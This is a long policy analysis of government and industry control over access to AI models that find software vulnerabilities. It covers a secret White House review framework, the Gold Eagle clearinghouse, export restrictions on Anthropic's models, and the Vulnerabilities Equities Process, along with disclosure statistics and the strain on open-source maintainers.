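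The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

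The White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that observers had expected to see it, because the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and these officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to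 sell.

According to the same report, the framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. The case for giving defenders an early start would be strongest for a frontier open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw or restrict it after publication. The exclusion may reflect a fear of burdening open development, but a voluntary review before publication would not have restricted anyone's use of the model afterwards.

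The trusted partners remain unknown. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting them, and the government did not announce a list with the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, most of whom have not. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models the framework covers. Without the text, the partners' names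 or a record of the reviews, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has led to any repairs.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse for vulnerabilities is more visible. Trump told the Treasury to form it within 30 days with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) announced it in mid-July as Gold Eagle and claimed it had already begun to receive and rank flaws.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how Gold Eagle works. Companies report flaws they have found with AI. Gold Eagle checks the reports, merges duplicates and decides which flaws are most urgent. It then informs the software's maker through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. It is also supposed to coordinate scanning, so that several organisations don't search the same code.

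Merging duplicates is probably the most useful of these functions. If ten companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainer may receive ten reports of one flaw and have to read them all to find that they match. A clearinghouse can do that matching once. It can't write the patch, however, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as coordinating work without directing companies to fix anything. The White House promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before". Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

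Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before they report. A 2015 federal law shields companies that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits and regulators, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The law firm Wiley Rein advised clients who were unsure whether they were protected to look for protection in the terms of participation.

Outside the intelligence agencies, the government has little capacity to evaluate models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The order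 gives Commerce only a consulting role. In November Trump also dismissed the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, a former head of cybersecurity at Unilever, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director about covered models.

A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies has firmer dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors would monitor how the companies control their own models, not repair other people's software.

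### Interventions outside the order

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor when Glasswing began. Shortly before the launch, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. In the spring, press reports described White House opposition to a plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing. Anthropic added about 150 on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order.

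The next intervention is much better documented. Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign access. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) called this an unusual step. Sacks, by then outside the government, publicly accused the company of recklessness. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) attributes the controls to a disagreement over whether Fable 5 was safe to deploy, and reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model entirely. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

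The directive applied to foreign nationals (Kerry, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). Companies that sell subscriptions seldom know their users' nationality, so a rule like this can shut out citizens too. The directive also covered Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders, so it affected people who were repairing software as well as ordinary customers. The research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using (quoted in Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

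Insurance Journal (2026) compared the directive with the order signed less than two weeks earlier and concluded that the administration was creating the licensing regime it had disclaimed. The two are legally compatible because the order's disclaimer did not cover export controls. But this distinction helps developers little, since the government can use those controls to stop their sales abroad whether or not they follow the voluntary process.

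Later in June, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress that GPT-5.6 would start "with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It said it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards this sequence as government approval in practice.

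That description fits what happened to GPT-5.6 fairly well. OpenAI complied with a request, and Altman's message shows that it would have acted differently without one. Nobody has shown that a law required it to comply, but the government had just forced a competitor to suspend two models. Sacks also opposed this course, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models departed from the president's own strategy for winning the AI race.

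The broader claim that the administration now dictates which companies can use the newest models has weaker support. CNBC reported it on 17 July, citing two unnamed people. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* took the report to mean that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists needed government approval. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's article. Both accounts could be true if officials approve the partners but not the release. Anthropic's autumn guide for applicants confirms joint review only for Specialized Access, its least restricted tier, and does not describe the government as choosing users of the other two.

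Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in June that joint selection could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. No public evidence shows that officials have rejected a partner for political reasons. But because the criteria are secret and the list is unpublished, a company rejected for such reasons would have trouble proving it.

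### Europe and other countries outside the first group

The European dispute began with banks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's eleven named launch partners, none of which was European. A bank in Frankfurt or London runs much of the same commercial software as JPMorganChase, but it also has its own code, which only its staff and suppliers can repair. Without the model, European banks had to search that code with weaker tools than their American competitor used.

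Euro-area ministers, the Bank of England and the European Commission all took up the question of access. OpenAI made Europe its own offer, and the press later reported access for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and for NATO. Giving access to a public agency would help less than giving it to the organisations that maintain the software. ENISA could test widely used products and warn member states, but it couldn't patch a bank's payment system.

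Britain was in a different position because its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview in April. The British government therefore knew about the danger early, but the testing didn't give British companies a way to repair their code.

Anthropic's June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, which the company would not name. According to the trade publication IDM, it extended to Australia and New Zealand, both close intelligence partners of the United States. The export-control directive came less than two weeks after the expansion, and foreign organisations learned that a US agency could override the developer's permission within days.

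The leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, met the following week. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that "tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should not have to rely on American companies, was prominent at the summit, although the leaders knew they could not rely on domestic AI alone. In August, after the directive had been lifted, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

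By late autumn a European company could apply for access, and Interact Software, which began in Manchester, had Anthropic's Defense Access. The formal position of allied countries has therefore improved since April, when selection was by invitation, but their access still depends on decisions in Washington that they can't see or appeal.

### The case for choosing by country, and the case against

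Keeping the model safe is the strongest reason to limit access by country. American courts and investigators can reach a company in Ohio more easily than one abroad, and background checks are harder to do across borders. But nationality is a poor measure of security. A large French bank probably protects its accounts better than a small American water utility does. Most users run the model on the developer's servers and never hold its trained parameters, so a careless partner is more likely to lose control of an account, which the developer can close, than to lose the model itself.

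A recipient's national law can be a better reason for exclusion. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library, and the company told the library's maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not promptly reporting the flaw to the government. A Chinese maker that used a restricted model to search its products would have to report the unrepaired flaws it found to the state, however honest its staff were. Australian and German companies are under no equivalent rule.

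One argument for wider access concerns alliances. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that abruptly cutting off all foreign use of the best models showed the administration had abandoned its programme for exporting American AI. Kerry, a former US official writing for the Brookings Institution, thinks the embargo will encourage other countries to seek AI they control. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy's volatility more than any one decision. That unpredictability matters to a hospital or bank that has to plan a year of repairs around a tool.

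Foreign buyers can turn to Chinese models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Axios, expects these to be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially if the models are open. Neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off an open model. Leicht also thinks that no other country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider. Allies therefore have little leverage now, which gives them a reason to build more.

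The United States has a more immediate interest in foreign access because Americans rely on software maintained abroad. Siemens, a German company, makes controllers that run American factories and utilities. Daniel Stenberg leads curl from Sweden, and the OpenBSD project is based in Canada. If the maintainers of such software can't use the best model, Americans who depend on it stay exposed.

The United States has made a similar mistake before. In the 1990s its export rules allowed American companies to sell web encryption abroad only with deliberately weak keys. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but the code for weak keys stayed in servers and browsers. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using a weak key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing. Many American websites were vulnerable. In both cases a rule aimed at foreigners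 left weaknesses in systems that Americans used, although the export rules made foreign software weaker, while withholding a model leaves it as it was.

Supporters of the restricted programmes can reply that excluded countries still receive the patches. In an invented example, a European hospital runs 200 programs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one intrusion in a year is about 87 per cent. If an American programme halves the risk in the 150 programs that the hospital shares with American users, the chance falls to about 71 per cent. Halving the risk in the other 50 as well would bring it to about 63 per cent. The hospital therefore gets about two-thirds of the possible benefit without access to the model, provided that it installs the patches promptly. The remaining third depends on local software that American partners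 have no reason to search.

This suggests a limited remedy that would add dozens of recipients rather than thousands. Developers could give priority abroad to makers of widely used software, whose fixes also protect Americans, and to one or two trusted security firms in each allied country, which would search local software for flaws on behalf of everyone else there.

The question of who should decide would remain open. A company answers to its shareholders and has reason to favour its customers. An elected government has a better claim to set security policy for its own citizens, who can vote it out, but a patient in a Spanish hospital has no vote in American elections. A treaty body with members from many countries would represent such patients better, but it would take years to set up and would let more governments see unrepaired flaws. In the meantime, publishing the criteria and the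 reasons for refusal would take little effort and would let an allied government see whether its organisations had failed a security test or had never been considered.

### Agencies that both repair and exploit flaws

The NSA benefits both when software flaws are repaired and when they are left open, because it protects the US government's most sensitive networks and also breaks into foreign ones. The executive order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered and gives the agency a part in running the clearinghouse. Under the voluntary process, the government can also use a new model for up to a month before other partners receive it. An agency could use that time to look for flaws to repair or exploit.

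The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and other matters. The framework, which is secret, determines whether those requirements stop an agency from searching for flaws to use in attacks.

The United States has for years handled this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have a few days to declare an interest. A board decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the military, as well as departments such as Treasury, Commerce, State and Energy. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to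 find the flaw, and what the government could learn by exploiting it. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The charter has exceptions for some agreements with foreign partners and for sensitive operations, and the details are classified. Few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its earlier internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government later reported to Congress that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, without publishing the number it kept.

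EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows, shows the harm a wrong decision can do. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after somebody stole it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it against machines that still lacked the patch, including many in British hospitals. Earlier disclosure would have given those hospitals years instead of weeks to update.

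AI models weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because a secret flaw is valuable to an agency only while others don't find it. The RAND study of private zero-days put the chance of public rediscovery at just under 6 per cent in a year. If the chance stays the same every year, it adds up as follows, with two invented higher rates for comparison:

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Chance within three years |
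|---|---|
| 6% | 17% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 40% | 78% |

An annual review is reasonable if others find 6 per cent of the withheld flaws each year, but not if they find 40 per cent before the board looks again. Nobody has measured the new rate, but a widely sold model that searches the same code in much the same way for every customer should raise it. An agency could respond by exploiting its flaws faster, before others find and fix them, instead of disclosing them. The public would then be better served by a quick decision to disclose, and a board that used to handle perhaps dozens of flaws a year can't debate thousands.

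Gold Eagle makes this more pressing, because it collects other people's discoveries. Neither the order nor the White House's announcement mentions the equities process. Wiley Rein describes flaws going to the software's makers through VINCE, as they should in a defensive clearinghouse, but its account does not rule out the NSA's attack teams also receiving them in the meantime. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* raised the same problem for banks, which need to know who will get access to the data and what they may use it for. The government would remove much of the doubt by adopting a public rule that it will report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker and will not use the flaw before a patch exists. The NSA would lose little, since it would not have had those flaws without the clearinghouse.

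Storing the reports is dangerous even if every agency behaves well. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reported that in November intruders got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, and that the bureau took those systems offline. Within days of that intrusion, according to Cybernews, there were also breaches at the FBI and of a system used by the CIA. Nothing published connects these attacks to Gold Eagle, but a central list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws in critical software would be worth more to an attacker than most of what those agencies lost.

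Other governments have the same conflict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies on defence, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The centre published its own equities process in 2018. The problem is worse for a foreign supplier. If Siemens finds a flaw in a controller and reports it to Gold Eagle, American utilities may get protection sooner. But the report would also give a foreign intelligence agency a way to break into every other plant that uses the controller, including plants in Germany. Siemens could instead repair the flaw before reporting it, but then the clearinghouse would learn of it too late to help coordinate the fix.

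## Finding, checking and fixing the flaws

The people who know the code have to repair it, no matter who collects the reports. Firefox is a good example of the process because its engineers described most of the steps in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

### One program, from search to patch

The engineers first had to decide where to look. Firefox handles the contents of a web page in a sandboxed process with few privileges, while a parent process has wider access to the machine. A malicious page can attack the sandboxed process directly, and an attacker who takes over that process can then send harmful messages to the parent. Mozilla used a mix of human judgement and automated signals to choose which files and functions the model should examine. If this kind of selection leaves out part of a program, nobody searches that part, and the developers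 may not notice the gap until an outsider reports a flaw there.

To find bugs, Mozilla ran many copies of the model at once, each on a temporary virtual machine with one file to examine. In its basic instruction, Mozilla told the model that this part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find it and build a test case. A model that can only read code may respond by inventing a plausible bug. In Mozilla's earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, false alarms were too common for the method to be practical on a large scale.

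Running the test cases solved most of that problem, because the system could drop any suspected flaw it failed to reproduce. But a test can mislead if it gives the attacker too much control. When the model looks for ways out of the sandbox, it plays an attacker who already controls the sandboxed process. Mozilla therefore lets it rewrite Firefox's code, but only the code that runs inside that process. If the model also changed the parent process, it could "prove" a flaw that no real attacker could use.

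Mozilla then rates each flaw's severity. It rates a flaw as high if ordinary browsing can trigger it, and judges this from the type of crash without building an exploit. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. One high-rated flaw is seldom enough to take over the browser, so this method overstates the danger by design, but skipping the exploit leaves engineers more time for repairs.

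Inflated ratings create more work for smaller projects, because every confirmed vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE. When Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, the maintainers judged 80 per cent of them to be ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg, about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year were also ordinary bugs. He can't just dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because somebody else can assign the CVE through an appeals process. Assessors also disagree about the severity of flaws that are clearly real. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* records a memory error in FFmpeg that Mythos Preview rated critical and an outside security firm rated high.

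Mozilla compares new findings with known bugs before its engineers work on them. The Linux kernel's security team had no such filter for outside reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the team's private mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a message that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and they couldn't see each other's reports because the list was private. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages and explaining that they had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

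The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to report the same bug at once, often on the same day. It still asks them to keep the code that triggers the bug private. The kernel's security team published no count of duplicates, but its experience suggests that searches with similar tools find many of the same bugs, which strengthens the case for fixing them early.

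A correct report can still fail if it is so long that the maintainer misses the important part, or if it describes an outdated version of the program. A patch can fail by breaking something that users rely on or by closing only one of several routes to the same flaw. The kernel's developers prefer to handle most bugs in public, partly because a small closed group is more likely to overlook a legitimate use of the code.

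Finally, Mozilla published the fixes. It grouped the flaws its own staff had found into three CVEs covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316 because the release also fixed flaws found by other means. Counting CVEs would therefore leave out almost all of the work.

### Anthropic's figures for open-source software

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic published results from its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. These results are separate from the total of more than 10,000 high or critical flaws that Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found.

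| Count on 22 May | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | |
| Suspected flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all suspected flaws |
| Of those 6,202, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Of those checked, real and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 | 14% |

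Six outside security firms did most of the checking. Of the 1,752 cases, 165 contained no flaw, and another 493 contained a real flaw that was less serious than the model had rated it. Mythos Preview was therefore much better at identifying flaws than at rating their severity.

Anthropic projected that the search had already turned up nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. It got this figure by applying the result for the checked flaws to all 6,202:

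6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

The calculation assumes that the 4,450 unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers had started with the most convincing cases and only half of the remainder were high or critical, the total would be about 3,320. The projection could instead be too low, because it leaves out 16,817 suspected flaws that the model did not rate high or critical, some of which people might rate higher.

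The reported flaws in the table are not a subset of the confirmed ones, because Anthropic reports flaws by two routes. Usually a person confirms the flaw first and then writes a report. At some maintainers' request, Anthropic had also sent 1,129 findings without that check, and the model had rated 175 of these high or critical. If the 530 reported flaws include all 175, only about 355 had come through human review.

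Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Adding these to the 355 gives 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the table, probably because the two counts use different ratings. The 1,094 includes only flaws that the model first rated high or critical, whereas the 1,182 may also include flaws whose ratings were raised by reviewers or maintainers.

Maintainers had not heard of most of the 23,019 flaws, so it would be wrong to calculate their fix rate as 75 divided by 23,019, or 0.3 per cent. The Next Web also wrongly applied the 14 per cent figure to the more than 10,000 flaws found in the whole programme. Many of those were in partners' own code, and Anthropic had not published how many of them the partners had fixed.

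Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the 22 May totals for flaws of all severities to a security mailing list. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects. Of those 97, 75 were high or critical, so they had patched only 22 of the other 1,066, or about 2 per cent. Maintainers were apparently dealing with the serious flaws first.

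Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day disclosure periods had not ended, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the volume of reports was overloading people who were already busy. It also said that high and critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the 455 still waiting and is too low.

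All the totals had grown by 2 November, the latest date on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The May figure for valid findings comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). It is higher than the 1,587 above because it includes findings of every severity.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
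| Valid after human review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those reported, sent without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Of those reported, patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But the number still unpatched tripled, because Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day while maintainers were patching about three. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports.

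The comparison is inexact because the November totals include findings from other Claude models, and some of the unreviewed reports are probably false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reported flaws had fallen since October because the company discovered that many were duplicates of its own findings and stopped counting them. "Valid" is also a generous category, since it includes flaws that others had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

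Even so, findings wait in a second queue before they are reported to any maintainer. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or not worth reporting. Anthropic acknowledges that many others were real flaws it had not yet had the capacity to report, so the software's maintainers could not yet begin to fix them.

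### A paid team and overloaded volunteers

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them in Firefox 150, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111 using AI models and older methods. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla had built its system around publicly available models before it got Mythos Preview, so it could swap in the stronger model.

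The AI model was only part of the reason for this speed. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, but fixed over 20 times as many flaws as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

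Several of those volunteers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. FFmpeg had the same problem before Mythos Preview existed. In *fuzzer and security issues*, written in August 2025, FFmpeg maintainer Niedermayer (2025) counted 17 open vulnerabilities among 57 open issues from Google's automated testing service. He noted that reports generated entirely by AI had also begun to arrive, and he asked others to help write fixes. The steady flow of security reports was one reason version 8.0 was late.

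In late May, halfway through the release cycle, curl's security team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release, a record for the project. The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts that they used the month to rest, review other people's contributions and work on parts of the program they had neglected. He thought the pause was possibly their best decision in a long while. He didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from it, but he would have been surprised if they had.

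A month's pause leaves some flaws open for a month longer, but losing an exhausted maintainer who knows the code would probably do more harm. The team could still act quickly when it had to. It brought its autumn release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, after a report of a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021.

### What a published patch gives away

A patch protects the users who install it, but it also reveals the flaw, which leaves everyone else in more danger than before. In open-source software, the fix may become visible before anyone can install it. Under curl's new rules for low- and medium-severity flaws, for example, a fix is public as soon as the maintainers add it to the shared code, perhaps several weeks before the next release.

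Projects try to limit this by controlling who learns the details of a flaw and when. Curl kept its high-severity flaw secret until the October release, but planned to warn the makers of Linux systems and its paying support customers in advance. The kernel's developers will delay publishing a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test it and prepare. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It made an exception for a dozen of the flaws from the Firefox work to show other projects what the models could do.

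Hiding a flaw report protects users less now that a model such as Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into an exploit in under a day.

An invented example shows how that affects users. Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every 3 days in one case and every 30 days in the other. The table gives the share of machines still vulnerable when an exploit appears.

| Exploit appears after | Half install every 3 days | Half install every 30 days |
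|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.2% | 52% |
| 7 days | 20% | 85% |
| 1 day | 79% | 98% |

If the first exploit takes four weeks to appear, quick updating protects almost everyone. If it appears after a day, even most quick updaters are exposed, though for a much shorter time than slower ones.

Figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws are harder to interpret than they look. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, so attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024.

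But a negative mean doesn't show how soon attackers exploit a flaw after a patch reveals it. If attackers exploit two flaws 20 days before the patch and a third 19 days after it, the mean is also minus seven. The mean can fall because attackers are using more flaws that nobody else knows about, even if they are no faster at learning from patches. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. The metrics in the report come from Mandiant's (2026) investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, so they predate Mythos Preview.

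The same report describes a case closer to the hazard. At least two groups were attacking a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, before Microsoft fixed it, and three more exploited it after the patches came out in late July. Those three may not have learned how to do it from the patches, since other attackers already knew, but organisations that had yet to install the patches were clearly still in danger.

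Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median time for a flaw to enter CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Rapid7 sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its own data show that attackers exploited only about 0.8 per cent of disclosed flaws in 2025, so most published patches did not lead to a known attack. That share may rise if AI makes exploits cheap enough to build for less attractive targets.

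### Getting the patch installed

The last stage that Anthropic's dashboard tracks is "patched upstream", which means that the maintainer has released a fix. The dashboard doesn't measure how many people have installed the fix. Installation can be slow, even for firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in these devices over the year, and took a median of 32 days.

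Installing a fix is especially difficult when one program contains a copy of another. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power-infrastructure company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library, libcurl, in a Windows system folder. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't, because another application had put the file there and a replacement built with different options would probably make that application crash. Thousands of Windows programs use libcurl, and many include their own copy. Some build the library into the program, where a scanner is less likely to detect it.

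Curl's maintainers had already fixed the flaws, so anyone counting patches would have considered them finished. But the power company still had to find out which application used the file and wait for that application's maker to release an update.

### What shortens the delay

Good reports save maintainers the most time at the start. The kernel's developers require a report to include the affected versions, a description of the problem, a way to reproduce it and the conditions under which it occurs. In *Documentation*, a proposal to clarify these rules, Tarreau (2026) observed that AI-assisted reports usually meet the standard if the sender has verified both the problem and the proposed fix.

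People have to verify the findings, though, and the search produces more than they can check. Anthropic's March policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), states that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding the company reports. By November, 63 per cent of Anthropic's reports had gone out without independent review. Some maintainers prefer this because they have their own tools and want the findings sooner. For others, it means a volunteer does the checking instead of a paid security firm. Under the same policy, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, which is probably the better safeguard for a small team.

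A patch that comes with the report can save even more work if someone has tested it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's official account responded to Anthropic's reports in April by pointing out that "there are real patches they sent". OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a project in which experts review the models' findings and test fixes before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers had accepted.

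Maintainers thus accepted 69 per cent of OpenAI's patches, which covers about 24 per cent of the issues if each patch fixes one. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard, because OpenAI counts a fix when maintainers accept it and Anthropic counts it when maintainers release it. OpenAI may also have written patches for the easier issues first. The acceptance rate is still good evidence that maintainers will use outside patches when experts have checked them.

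Somebody who knows the program must review even a good patch, so projects also need paid maintainers. Companies that depend on the software seem reluctant to pay for them. During curl's July pause, Stenberg continued to support paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to sign a contract, but none did. OpenAI has committed $17 million to open-source security and maintainers, but this includes credits for its own models as well as direct support.

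Automatic updates, which browsers already use, shorten the period in which a published patch helps attackers. Anthropic advises developers to make updates as easy as possible and to be more persistent with users running versions with known flaws. These measures do little for copies of a library inside other products, unless the makers of those products update automatically too.

Where patches arrive late or not at all, users need protections that work without them. Anthropic points to basic measures recommended by NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at sign-in, and logs that help staff notice an intruder. These can make a flaw harder to reach or limit what an attacker does after exploiting it, but they don't remove the flaw.

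Developers can also change a program's design so that a whole class of flaws becomes useless to attackers. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times in recent years by altering "prototypes", shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the parent process by default instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs from the AI search, they saw that the model had tried to escape this way many times and failed.

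No single design change would prevent every flaw. Many flaws in older software come from mistakes in handling memory, which languages such as Rust largely prevent. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities (17 per cent) that the curl project had confirmed in 2026, but somebody would still have had to find and fix the other 67.

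## Deciding how long the head start lasts

A head start is long enough if defenders can find the important flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers have a similar model. The developer can speed up the repairs with money and staff, but the only date it controls is its own release date. It can't decide when a competitor catches up, when somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, or when someone steals the original. Once any of these events gives attackers the capability, further delay does little except keep the model from ordinary users.

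### How quickly other models catch up

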